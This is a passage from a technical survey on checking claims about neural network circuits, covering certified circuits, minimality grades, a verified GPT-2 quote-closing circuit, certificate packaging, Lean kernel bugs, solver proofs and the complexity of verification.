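The encoding runs the whole model on $z$ and copies the values of the non-circuit parts into a circuit that runs on $x$. This is like resampling ablation with every possible draw at once. It is less pessimistic than the pessimal ablation used in compact proofs, because all the inserted values come from the same input and so can occur together.

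On CIFAR-10, circuits found with zero ablation passed this test in 46.4% of cases, and circuits found with mean ablation passed in 33.3%. These figures exclude the 31% of cases in which the solver ran out of time. The certified circuits all passed, but they took about 90 minutes each to find and contained 65.6 of the model's 72 filters on average.

This guarantee is weak when the region is small, because the inserted values come from images almost identical to $x$ and so carry nearly all the information that the ablated parts would have had anyway. If the region shrank to the single image $x$, even an empty circuit would pass, because every part would receive its own value. A similar failure occurred once when Hadad and colleagues combined the two guarantees. The search removed every component, and they excluded the result. A checker should therefore test whether the empty circuit passes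 before relying on a certificate of this kind.

### Four grades of minimality

A certified circuit can still contain parts it doesn't need. Wang and colleagues' minimality test let the builder choose a favourable subset for each head. Hadad and colleagues define four grades that leave no such choice, and illustrate them with a model that combines six components by XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The model reads two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$:

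$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = 0$$

The duplicates cancel, so the model outputs $x_2$. A circuit works if the XOR of its components is also $x_2$ on every input.

| Grade | Requirement for a working circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | there is at least one component whose removal breaks it | $v_1, v_6$ |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
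| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | no working circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

The locally minimal circuit shows why it isn't enough to remove components one at a time. Without $v_2$ the output is wrong, and likewise without $v_3$, but without both it is right again. (For the weakest grade, Hadad and colleagues give $v_1$ to $v_5$ as a circuit that meets no stricter one. This is a slip, since removing any one of those five changes the output, which makes the circuit locally minimal. The pair in the table does fit, because $v_6$ is idle.)

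Stricter grades of minimality take more queries. In a model with 34 components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about six queries, but guaranteeing a locally minimal one can take up to 595.

If adding a component to a working circuit never broke it, one pass through the components would be enough to establish subset-minimality. The XOR model violates this condition, since $v_1$ works alone but not together with $v_2$. Models with components that push against the right answer, as some IOI heads do, can violate it too. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds when the claim covers altered inputs and altered ablation values at the same time, provided the values of different components can occur in any combination. This is a strong assumption, since two neurons that always rise and fall together violate it.

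Finding the smallest possible circuit starts with blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the model. Under the same condition, every working circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, so the smallest collection with a member from each is the smallest working circuit. On the MNIST network, this search was limited to the 6,579 groups of up to three neurons and took thousands of queries for a single image. Stopping at three gives only a lower bound on the smallest circuit's size, but in some runs the simple one-pass search had already found a circuit of that size.

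### A verified circuit in a GPT-2-sized model

GPT-2 small is harder to verify than the MNIST network partly because it is larger, with 124 million parameters instead of 10,479. Its attention layers also multiply queries by keys, both of which depend on the input, so the solver has to handle products of unknowns instead of linear equations. Layer normalisation adds square roots and division. Somani changed the model to remove these operations from the part to be verified.

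The task is to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. Only the logits of the two marks count. Somani defines four properties of a circuit on a fixed list of prompts:

| Property | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | the circuit chooses the same mark as a reference program on every prompt |
| Invariance | the circuit makes the same choice on prompts that differ only in irrelevant text |
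| Edge necessity | for every edge, zero-ablating it changes the choice on at least one prompt |
| Robustness | changing every number in the final residual vector by up to $\varepsilon$ never changes the choice |

For equivalence, the solver looks for a prompt $x$ in the domain $D$ on which the circuit's choice $d(x)$ differs from the program's choice $P(x)$:

$$\exists x \in D:\quad d(x) \ne P(x)$$

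Invariance then follows if the reference program ignores the irrelevant text. To show that an edge is necessary, the solver has to produce a prompt rather than rule one out.

Robustness has a simple formula once the final normalisation layer is gone, because each logit is then a linear function $u_t^\top r + b_t$ of the residual vector $r$. Let $m_{y,t}(x)$ be the lead of the chosen mark $y$ over a rival $t$. If every number in $r$ may change by up to $\varepsilon$, the lead can shrink by at most $\varepsilon\,\|u_y - u_t\|_1$, where the norm adds up the absolute differences between the two marks' weights. The choice is therefore safe up to the radius

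$$\rho(x) = \min_{t \ne y} \frac{m_{y,t}(x)}{\|u_y - u_t\|_1}$$

For example, a lead of 0.6 and a total weight difference of 40 would give a radius of 0.015. The formula is exact because the allowed changes include the worst combination.

The verified circuit has three edges, which run from the token embedding to the first MLP layer, from that layer to one attention head, and from that head to the logits. All four properties held on 1,280 prompts, half for each mark. The smallest radius was 0.01515, above the required 0.01. It is hard to say how much protection this gives, because the radius applies to internal numbers and not to text.

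The whole check took 66.61 seconds, with no measurable time in solver search. For a given prompt, the program determines where the head attends, and the verifier can compute the rest of the circuit in exact fractions. Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would be enough to compare its choices with the program's. The exact calculation adds the robustness guarantee, which covers infinitely many perturbations. It is also much faster than a general encoding, which took about 494 seconds to build for one prompt and would have taken about a week for all 1,280.

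Removing any of the three edges changed the choice on exactly 640 prompts, which is every prompt of one type. This shows that each edge is necessary, but it adds less than it seems to, because one would expect the same result from a chain. Cutting the chain anywhere stops all information about the opening mark, so the circuit gives the same answer every time and gets half the prompts wrong.

### How Somani altered the model

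The path to this circuit had four steps:

1. Train a GPT-2-sized model with piecewise-linear replacements for softmax and for the nonlinear function in the MLP layers.
2. Remove all 25 normalisation layers during further training.
3. Replace the query-key part of two attention heads with short programs that choose where to attend from the identities and positions of the tokens.
4. Adjust only the value and output matrices of those two heads until the model and the circuit got all 1,280 prompts right. Hashes of all other parameters confirm that they stayed the same.

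One of the two heads then turned out unnecessary. Steps 1 and 2 raised the model's loss on web text from 3.134 to 3.206, and removing normalisation accounts for only 0.009 of the increase.

Somani installed programs because searching for an exact circuit had failed. In the model without normalisation layers, Somani ran three rounds of selecting circuits on one set of prompts and testing them on fresh ones. The quote circuits from the first two rounds got all 256 fresh prompts right, but the 17-edge circuit from the last round missed one of 512. For a second task, choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket, successive circuits scored 247 out of 256, 255 out of 256 and 512 out of 512, but the last had 340 edges and used all 144 of the model's attention heads. The two tasks need the same operation on different characters, so the difference must lie in how this model happened to learn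 them. A single counterexample refutes an exact claim, even though 255 out of 256 would count as an excellent result by the usual standards of circuit research.

The certificate for the quote circuit covers only the 1,280 prompts that Somani also used to choose the programs and adjust the heads, and the solver found a counterexample outside that list. The proof shows that the circuit can do the task alone on those prompts, but the full model has another way of closing quotes. When Somani removed both program heads, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the prompts, so it depends on the two heads for only 24.

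This backup existed before Somani installed the programs. In earlier attempts that retrained the whole model, the programs ended up making no difference to the model's choices. Step 4 prevents retraining from creating a new way to bypass them, because removing the heads also removes everything that step 4 adjusts.

### From one input to its neighbourhood

Full verification may be more than a claim needs. Many findings about attention heads are of the form "on this sentence, the head attends most to that token", and a checker may only want to know whether a tiny change to the input would overturn them. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a method for this that works on unmodified models. (Anani and colleagues' certificates cover a different sort of change, to the dataset used to find a circuit.)

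The method computes a set meant to contain every value that the model can produce when each number in the token embeddings changes by up to $\varepsilon$. If the finding holds for the whole set, it holds for every such change. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the set may include values that the model never produces and the method doesn't search for actual counterexamples.

Simpler methods track a separate range for each number, which loses the connection between queries and keys that depend on the same input. Zhang and colleagues keep the connection by writing the attention scores as polynomials. Let $\alpha$ be the change to the input, scaled so that every entry is between −1 and 1. In the simplest case, a rival token's score minus the top token's score is a quadratic function of $\alpha$, with an easy upper bound:

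$$c + a^\top\alpha + \alpha^\top H \alpha \;\le\; c + \|a\|_1 + \sum_k \max(0, H_{kk}) + 2\sum_{k<l} |H_{kl}|$$

If the right-hand side is negative for every rival token, the head's top token can't change. GPT-2 applies normalisation before attention, so the bound needs an extra error term.

They also use the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. The ranges alone would allow the first two to tie at 0.5. But the three minimums add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a tie is impossible.

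Zhang and colleagues compared certified findings with those that still held after a program searched for a change that would overturn them. The attention rows are about whether a head's top token stays the same.

| Model and finding | $\varepsilon$ | Certified | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, attention in the first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, attention in the second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
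| GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), attention in the second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| GPT-2 small, predicted next token | 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-2 small, predicted next token | 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

The attention results come from only three to five texts per model, and GPT-2 medium took about 45 minutes per text.

The most interesting result is about two heads in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, 0.1 and 0.10, which Wang and colleagues had classified as duplicate-token heads. On 60 IOI prompts with $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, Zhang and colleagues could certify the top token of head 0.10 every time, but that of head 0.1 only once. Head 0.1 also showed the expected attention on only 36 of the unaltered prompts, compared with 60 for head 0.10, so Zhang and colleagues overstate when they describe the difference as invisible to ordinary inspection. The certificates do show a wider gap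 than those counts.

A head can have stable attention without being important. In a toy model with two heads per layer, Zhang and colleagues found that the head with more stable attention was less necessary, because the task required attention to shift with the input.

These certificates warrant caution because they rely partly on estimated error bounds. For layers after the first, the method approximates the earlier layers by a linear map and has to bound the error. Zhang and colleagues derive a valid bound but don't use it, because it is at least 75 times larger than their estimate in the toy model where they compared the two. Instead, they sample 30 points in the region and multiply the largest error by a safety factor. They estimate part of the bound for next-token predictions in a similar way. With an earlier safety factor of 1.5 there, the method certified two predictions that an attack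 then overturned. Raising the factor to 2 removed those two errors, but that part of the bound is still an estimate.

Some published figures also seem to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' statement that none of their certificates proved false. One test checks whether a head in GPT-2's first layer keeps enough of its attention on a chosen token. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, they certified 95.4% of cases, but only 89.0% survived the attack. At 0.005, the figures were 85.4% and 44.8%. A valid certificate rules out any successful attack, so many of these certificates must be wrong unless the two columns measure different things.

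The neighbourhoods are tiny as well. In BERT-tiny, a small language model that Zhang and colleagues also tested, radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance between the two closest tokens in the vocabulary, so no other sentence falls inside such a region. For larger regions that contained five paraphrases of a sentence, they could certify the top token of BERT-tiny's more stable first-layer head in only 43% to 57% of cases.

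### Verifying a model as it is, or rebuilding it

A certificate for a rebuilt version of a model has little value for people who already use the original. Applying it to the original would require a proof that the two models behave alike, which is no easier than verifying the original. An auditor therefore has to work with the original model. At present, that limits the auditor to networks the size of Hadad and colleagues' or, in larger models, to claims as modest as where one attention head attends on inputs close to one text.

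Developers can make a model easier to verify before they release it. The certificate then covers the model that people will run, and part of the explanation is true by construction because the developers built in the mechanism instead of inferring it. Gross's suggestion to retrain models to remove noise is based on the same idea. Somani's results suggest that the loss in quality can be small, although Somani measured it only by perplexity.

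The unverified parts of the model pose a harder problem. To draw conclusions about the full model's behaviour from the certificate, a developer has to remove backup routes like the one for closing quotes, or verify them too. Nobody has shown how to do either at GPT-2's scale.

Replacing softmax and removing normalisation are among the more worthwhile alterations, because they reduce quality slightly, and only once, but make every later claim about the model easier to encode. In Somani's smallest models, removing normalisation was enough to turn an inconclusive robustness check into a proof. A program for closing quotation marks, by contrast, helps with only one of a language model's many behaviours.

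## Packaging the artifact so that a stranger can re-run it

Somani's proof about closing quotation marks covers one altered model and one list of 1,280 prompts. A stranger needs exactly those weights and prompts to check it, and most of the other results described so far are just as specific. Someone who has only the paper must guess some details. If their numbers differ from the paper's, the cause could be an error in the claim or a wrong guess.

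### What the checker does with each part

A builder should hand over six things, which the checker can take in this order:

1. The statement. The checker reads it before looking at any evidence, and decides whether this model, domain, measure and threshold are the ones that matter. There is no point in confirming a claim that nobody needs.
2. The hashes. Any change to a file changes its hash, so the checker hashes every file, for example with the standard function SHA-256, and compares the results with the builder's list.
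3. The weights. If possible, the checker downloads them from whoever published the model and hashes that copy too. A match with the builder's own copy shows only that the file hasn't changed since the builder hashed it.
4. The data. This means the exact tokens, any partner prompts used for ablation and, for a statistical test, the program that generates fresh examples. The checker reads a sample to see whether it fits the stated domain.
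5. The code, with the version of every library. The checker runs it in a sandbox, where it can't touch anything else, and ideally rewrites the part that computes the measure. For a compact proof, the checker must also read the argument $Q$ that the program $C$ is sound.
6. The certificate. The checker runs the fixed procedure and compares the outcome with the statement.

The comparison in the last step usually needs a tolerance because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In the common 32-bit number format, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 equals 0 because the format cannot represent 16,777,217, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 equals 1. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) points out that graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order on each run. A correct replay can therefore differ slightly from the original.

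### BlockCert

Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, built a package of this kind for transformers. It treats a model as a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. For each block the builder produces a replacement in a simple standard format, together with a certificate in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The certificate contains:

- the model's name, the block's number, a description of the prompts and the thresholds for passing;
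- the measured errors;
- SHA-256 hashes of the files that hold the weights, the recorded activations, the attention masks and the biases;
- a verdict, certified or not.

To measure the error, the builder records the original block's inputs and outputs on some prompts, then feeds the same inputs to the replacement. The error at a token is the distance $\|\hat{x} - x\|_2$ between the two outputs. Activation coverage is the share of tokens with an error below a small tolerance, such as 0.01. Loss coverage is the share of the model's loss that comes from tokens whose loss barely changes when the replacement is used. Andric typically certifies a block if activation coverage is at least 94% and loss coverage is at least 90%.

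A small command-line tool checks that the hashes match, recomputes the errors and coverage, and checks that the verdict follows from them.

| Model | Blocks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | block 0, on two prompts | average error of 0.0000002, coverage of almost 100% |
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) | all 22 | average activation coverage from 94.5% to 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0, 5 and 10 | all three certified |

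Andric also replaced all 22 of TinyLlama's blocks at once. On ten test prompts, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 253.1618 before the replacement and differed by 0.00006 afterward. The replay took about 16 seconds on a laptop.

These numbers are so good because the replacements are copies of the original blocks, with the same architecture and weights. The only errors come from small numerical differences between two programs that do the same calculation. A valid certificate therefore explains nothing about the mechanism. It has the same defect as the causal scrubbing hypothesis that every node represents everything about the input.

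The errors also cover only the recorded prompts. The larger set had ten prompts with 251 tokens in total. When Andric moved five TinyLlama blocks from a set of four prompts to this one, coverage hardly changed, but one would expect that of a copy. Andric acknowledges both limits and calls the certificates "replayable, hash-tied empirical summaries". (A checker should also record the activations afresh from the original model. A builder who had tampered with the recorded ones could simply hash the altered file.)

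The format could still be useful if it contained a real explanation. A builder could replace a block with a short program that describes what the block's heads do, and keep the same fields, hashes and checking tool. A small error would then be evidence for the explanation.

### A correct theorem with a useless bound

An error in one block changes the input to the next, so small errors can grow. Andric proved a bound on the total in Lean, a proof assistant. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the largest error of block $i$, and let $L_i$ be its Lipschitz constant, the most by which the block can magnify a difference between two inputs. If $F$ is the original model and $\hat{F}$ the one with replaced blocks, then

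$$\|\hat{F}(x) - F(x)\| \le \sum_{i=0}^{L-1}\Big(\varepsilon_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{L-1} L_j\Big)$$

where $L$ without a subscript is the number of blocks. With two blocks that each have an error of 0.01, and a constant of 3 for the second, the total is at most $0.01 \times 3 + 0.01 = 0.04$.

The constants are enormous for real blocks. Andric's upper bounds on them for five of TinyLlama's blocks range from about 160,000 to 600,000. Those five alone push the bound on the total error above $10^{18}$, whereas the largest error Andric observed in the combined model was 2.13. The same compounding, in a milder form, spoils compact proofs of deep networks. The constants are also not fully general, because the part for the MLP layers holds only within a small region of inputs.

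The values of $\varepsilon_i$ look wrong as well. Andric lists 0.0066 as block 5's worst error, but the block's activation coverage at a tolerance of 0.01 is about 95%, so about one token in twenty has an error above 0.01. The listed figure matches the block's average error on the smaller set of prompts. A checker who computed the maximum from its definition, instead of re-running the code, would probably notice the discrepancy.

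### Proof-carrying code

In 1997, the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which the producer of a program attaches a proof that the program obeys a safety policy, such as never touching another program's memory. The computer that receives the program checks the proof before running it, so the computer's owner doesn't need to trust the producer. This idea inspired BlockCert, although its certificates contain measurements instead of proofs.

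The scheme is worthwhile only if the checking program is much simpler than whatever produced the proof. Proof assistants such as Lean follow the same principle. People and AI systems may find a proof by any method, but a small program called the kernel has to accept every step, so the kernel is part of the trusted base.

Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two that let a malicious program obtain a proof of any statement, including a contradiction. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The second, which Ramana Kumar found, got past even the procedure that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Errors outside the kernel can be just as damaging. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof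 that Lean accepted because of a flaw in a function for cutting up strings.

The obvious precaution is a second kernel by a different author. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents one that can check the whole of Lean's main mathematics library and runs 20% to 50% slower than the original. Replaying a proof in the same kernel isn't enough. In *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, from the public test suite Lean Kernel Arena, several versions of the official kernel repeated their mistake on replay, while kernels that independently rebuilt the faulty object rejected it. Even two kernels can both accept a false proof. As *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* recounts, a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel, through two unrelated bugs.

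The checker must also look at what a proof assumes. Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof with the word "sorry" or add new axioms, but it also has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) counts a certificate as valid only if the kernel accepts it and this list contains nothing beyond three standard axioms and any assumptions the builder has declared. Koomullil sorts the declared assumptions into unproved mathematics, cryptographic assumptions, and judgements by people or machine-learning models. An artifact that identifies its weights by a hash relies on the cryptographic assumption that nobody will find two files with the same hash.

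One entry on the list shows the use of native_decide, a shortcut that runs a compiled program instead of checking the proof step by step. This is much faster but requires trusting Lean's compiler as well. Pandey (2026) notes in *The Refutation Gap* that a reader who never sees the list can't tell whether a proof uses the shortcut.

### Whether the statement matches the claim

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't confirm that the formal statement means what the builder says in English.

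In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to resolve 100 open conjectures in geometry. Two of its answers were correct for the questions as written, but only because the questions had left out conditions. In one, setting a number $a$ to zero made the equation impose no real condition. Khaitan and colleagues excluded both.

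They also had one model translate each formal statement back into English, without repairing it, and a second model compare the translation with the original conjecture. This exposed two mismatches in earlier drafts, and one of them would have made an assumption of the theorem empty. The comparison takes little effort and doesn't rely on whoever wrote the formal version, but it isn't a proof, because a language model can miss a discrepancy.

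Another useful test is to compare a result with a number from another source. Pandey was searching for small circuits that compute certain matrices used in encryption, but had built some of the matrices with the wrong pattern. Checking the circuits against those matrices could not have revealed the error. Comparing one circuit's gate count of 134 with the published figure of 121 did reveal it.

For a performance bound, the formal statement can be close to the informal one if everyone agrees on what counts as a right answer. A claim such as "this head copies names" is much harder to formalize faithfully, because most of the disagreement is about what the words mean. In either case, the checker should write the formal statement, or at least approve it, before seeing the proof. Lean has a tool for this called comparator. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, the checker supplies a trusted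 file with the statement, the builder supplies a file with the proof, and the tool confirms that the two statements are the same, that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts it. According to Ecosyste.ms, it also compares the definitions behind the statement, so a builder can't pass by redefining "accuracy". Lean's reference manual recommends using comparator with external kernels for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI".

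### The formal model and the running program

A proof about a network applies to a mathematical object, which can differ from the program people run. People usually export the model from PyTorch to ONNX, an exchange format that a verifier reads, and George and colleagues describe how this step can introduce differences. An export that records one run misses any branch that the run didn't take, and a different convention for padding or masking results in a valid proof about a slightly different network.

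Their remedy is to define the network once in Lean, then use that definition both to run the network and to prove properties of it. The proofs do not cover code for graphics processors, so George and colleagues separately assume that this code matches the formal definition. The formal statement of a property can also be ambiguous. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) presents a standard language for stating such properties and defines its meaning in Agda, another proof assistant.

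Rounding causes a further gap, as it does for compact proofs. George and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard (2020), who used rounding errors to refute robustness claims about neural networks. A proof can include rounding, but this makes the computation much slower. In one experiment on a small controller, a stage that took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch took about 1,212 seconds with a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic in Lean.

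Existing tools for verifying ordinary software don't solve the problem yet. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight of them on 912 tasks. The most successful, CBMC, gave 375 right answers with its best settings, raised 69 false alarms, and reached no verdict on the other 468. Another tool, PeSCo, wrongly declared a property true in up to 27 cases, a more dangerous mistake than a false alarm.

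### Solvers that produce proofs

A solver's counterexample is easy to check. But when a solver reports that none exists, anyone checking that result has to trust a large, heavily optimised program, unless the solver also produces a proof.

Marabou, a widely used solver for neural networks, can produce a proof that a problem has no solution. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes the method. The proof follows the solver's search, branching each time the solver splits the problem on a ReLU. At the end of every branch, only linear equations and limits on the variables remain. The solver supplies a list of multipliers that combines the equations into a single equation that cannot hold within those limits. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such a list exists whenever a branch has no solution.

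Suppose that on one branch both ReLUs of a small network are on. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the network's inputs, and let $b_i$ and $f_i$ be the input and output of ReLU $i$. Three of the equations are

$$x_1 - x_2 - b_1 = 0,\qquad -2f_1 - b_2 = 0,\qquad b_1 - f_1 = 0$$

and the limits include $x_1 \ge 2$, $x_2 \le 1$ and $b_2 \ge 0$. The solver supplies the multipliers −2, 1 and −2. Multiplying each equation by its number and adding them up gives

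$$-2x_1 + 2x_2 - b_2 = 0$$

But the left side can be at most $-4 + 2 - 0 = -2$, so no input satisfies all the constraints. The solver had to search for the multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply, add, and confirm that the proof starts from the right problem and that every split covers both cases.

The researchers tested this on 113 properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Producing proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them took less time than solving. Of about 1.46 million branch ends, 77 failed the check, probably because of rounding. A second solver with more reliable arithmetic settled each of the 77 in under 20 seconds, and all of Marabou's answers were right. In that version, the proof didn't cover a preprocessing step that ran before the proof began. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) notes that proof production still works with only some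 of the solver's features.

The program that checks the proofs must then be trusted too. Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, so it could have rounding errors of its own. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a replacement, Imarabou, that uses exact arithmetic, and proved its core correct in the proof assistant Imandra. The proof covers the use of Farkas' lemma and several facts about splitting, but not yet the whole program.

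On 90 queries about a navigating robot, Marabou's own checker took about 0.05 seconds per proof and Imarabou took about 106 seconds. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures chosen to make verification easy, and expect faster ones to help. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a format in which any solver could export its multipliers as exact fractions, so that the checker needs no floating-point arithmetic.

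Shorter proofs also help. A solver stores many intermediate facts during its search, and many of them are irrelevant to the final contradiction. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) traces which facts each contradiction depends on and deletes the rest. Its best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the solver's running time. The method can't remove branches, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that proof size depends heavily on the number of branches.

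## Whether checking costs less than producing

If a solver needs a billion branches to prove a claim about a network, the checker may have to go through a billion branches too. By contrast, Cole spent three years searching for two factors that his audience could multiply in under an hour. Whether a claim about a network is also much easier to check than to produce depends on the method, and answering that question requires separating the work of finding the explanation, producing the certificate, and checking it.

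| Artifact | Finding the explanation | Producing the certificate | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation test | searching through many possible circuits | running the test | running the test again |
| Causal scrubbing | working out what each part represents | running the swaps | running the swaps again |
| Compact proof | working out the mechanism, and proving that the bounding program is sound | running the program | running the program again, and reading the soundness proof |
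| Solver, claim false | finding the circuit | the solver's search | one run of the model and the circuit |
| Solver, claim true | finding the circuit | the solver's search | going through a proof with as many branches as the search |
| Lean proof | finding the idea | writing it out formally | running the kernel, and reading the statement |

### Running it again

An ablation test outputs only a set of measurements. A checker who doubts them has to repeat the runs, because invented measurements look just like real ones. The same is true of causal scrubbing. The checker therefore does as much work on the test as the builder did, and skips only the search that came before it.

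Checking a claim can take far fewer runs than producing it. Suppose a builder tries 500 sets of attention heads on 1,000 prompts each, picks the best set, and tests it on 10,000 fresh prompts. The builder needs 510,000 runs, while the checker, who repeats only the final test, needs 10,000. But if the builder took the heads from an earlier paper, both need 10,000 runs.

The checker of a compact proof also repeats the builder's computation by running the program $C$ again, but this takes less computation than brute force. For the largest-of-four model, the cubic proof by Gross and colleagues takes about $2^{22}$ times fewer operations by the published estimates, or $2^{15}$ times fewer by the direct count.

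The cubic proof's advantage over brute force grows with the length of the sequence, according to their formulas. With $v$ possible tokens, $k$ numbers in the sequence and vectors of length $d$, brute force takes time proportional to $v^{k+1}kd$, and the cubic proof takes time proportional to $v^3k^2$. The ratio is $v^{k-2}d/k$. With 64 tokens, each extra number in the sequence multiplies this ratio by more than 50.

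The cubic proof compares less favorably with sampling than with brute force. By the direct count, it takes about as much computation as 512 runs of the model. Asiaee's formula implies that 512 random runs would estimate average accuracy to within about 6 percentage points, with 95% confidence. So for roughly the same computation, the checker can get either that estimate or a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy of about 95%.

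None of this includes the researchers' time, which must have far exceeded the minute that brute force takes on four numbers. The effort makes more sense when brute force is impossible, as it is for 20 numbers, or when one explanation applies to many models. Gross and colleagues used the same soundness argument for 755 models, so they had to develop it only once.

### When a solver's proof is as long as its search

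Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, however long the solver took to find it. If no counterexample exists, the checker needs a proof that covers every case. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes how Marabou's proofs repeat every split in its search. The number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. If a network has 30 ReLUs and the solver can't rule out any combination early, the proof has about a billion branches.

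Within each branch, the checker does less work than the solver because the proof supplies the multipliers that the solver had to find. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* points out that using them doesn't require division. A proof can also be very short if the solver's bounds prove the claim without any splits. Isac and colleagues give a small example whose proof is a single node with two intermediate facts.

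SAT solvers, which decide whether a true-or-false formula has a solution, show what happens at the other extreme. Their certificates list new conditions that follow from earlier ones, with hints about which earlier ones to use. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, gives an example with three variables and six conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}
&x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3, && x_1 \lor x_2 \lor \neg x_3, && x_1 \lor \neg x_2,\\
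&\neg x_1 \lor x_2, && \neg x_1 \lor \neg x_2 \lor x_3, && \neg x_1 \lor \neg x_2 \lor \neg x_3
\end{aligned}$$

The first two conditions give $x_1 \lor x_2$, and the third then gives $x_1$. The last two give $\neg x_1 \lor \neg x_2$, and the fourth then gives $\neg x_1$. Since $x_1$ and $\neg x_1$ contradict each other, the formula has no solution. The certificate has five steps, while trying every assignment would take eight.

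On hard problems the certificates become enormous. When Szeider re-solved the empty-hexagon problem, a question about which shapes must appear among points in a plane, they came to 174 terabytes. Szeider's tool checks a certificate while the solver is still writing it, without storing it, and needed less than 4 gigabytes of memory for a certificate of around 500 gigabytes. No certificates were kept from the first formalisation of the empty-hexagon result, so anyone who doubts that result has to repeat the whole computation and check it as well, which takes more work than producing it did.

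### Why failure is easier to certify than success

Questions like Cole's belong to a class that complexity theory calls NP. A question is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow polynomially, or no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The question "Does any input violate this claim about this network?" is in NP because a violating input serves as the certificate. It is also NP-complete, meaning that a fast way to answer it would give a fast way to answer every question in NP.

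Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts how Levent Alpöge used AI to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions in July 2026. The conjecture says, roughly, that if a certain measure of how a polynomial function stretches space is the same non-zero number everywhere, then the function is reversible. For Alpöge's function the number is always −2, but the function sends several points to the same place, so it can't be reversed. The function fits in one social media post, and other mathematicians could easily verify it.

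The statement that no input violates a claim belongs to coNP, the counterpart of NP. A list of every input and its output would prove the statement, but the list's length grows exponentially with the length of the input. If every true statement of this kind had a short certificate, NP and coNP would be the same class, and most complexity theorists doubt that.

A particular claim may still have a short certificate. In 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has one, even though checking directly that no smaller number above 1 divides it can take a long search. The certificate is short because the arithmetic of primes has structure that a proof can use. Compact proofs likewise depend on a model happening to have usable structure. The largest-of-four model attends to large numbers in a regular way, and the proof uses that regularity.

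### How hard it is to find a circuit

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies questions about circuits in this way. It studies MLPs and treats each neuron as a separate part.

It is NP-complete to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input. There are about 131 million ways to choose 10 neurons from 34, but once a builder proposes a set, the checker only has to run the circuit and the whole network on that input and compare the results. As with Cole's factors, checking a proposed answer can take far less work than finding one.

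Checking a circuit is no longer easy when the circuit has to match the model on *every* input. The problem of finding such a circuit is then $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, one level above NP. Even a checker given the right circuit must rule out every possible counterexample. If correct circuits always had short certificates, NP would equal coNP.

| Question about a network | On one input or a fixed list | On all inputs |
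|---|---|---|
| Is there a small circuit that works alone? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Does ablating some small set of neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does some small set carry another input's answer when patched in? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
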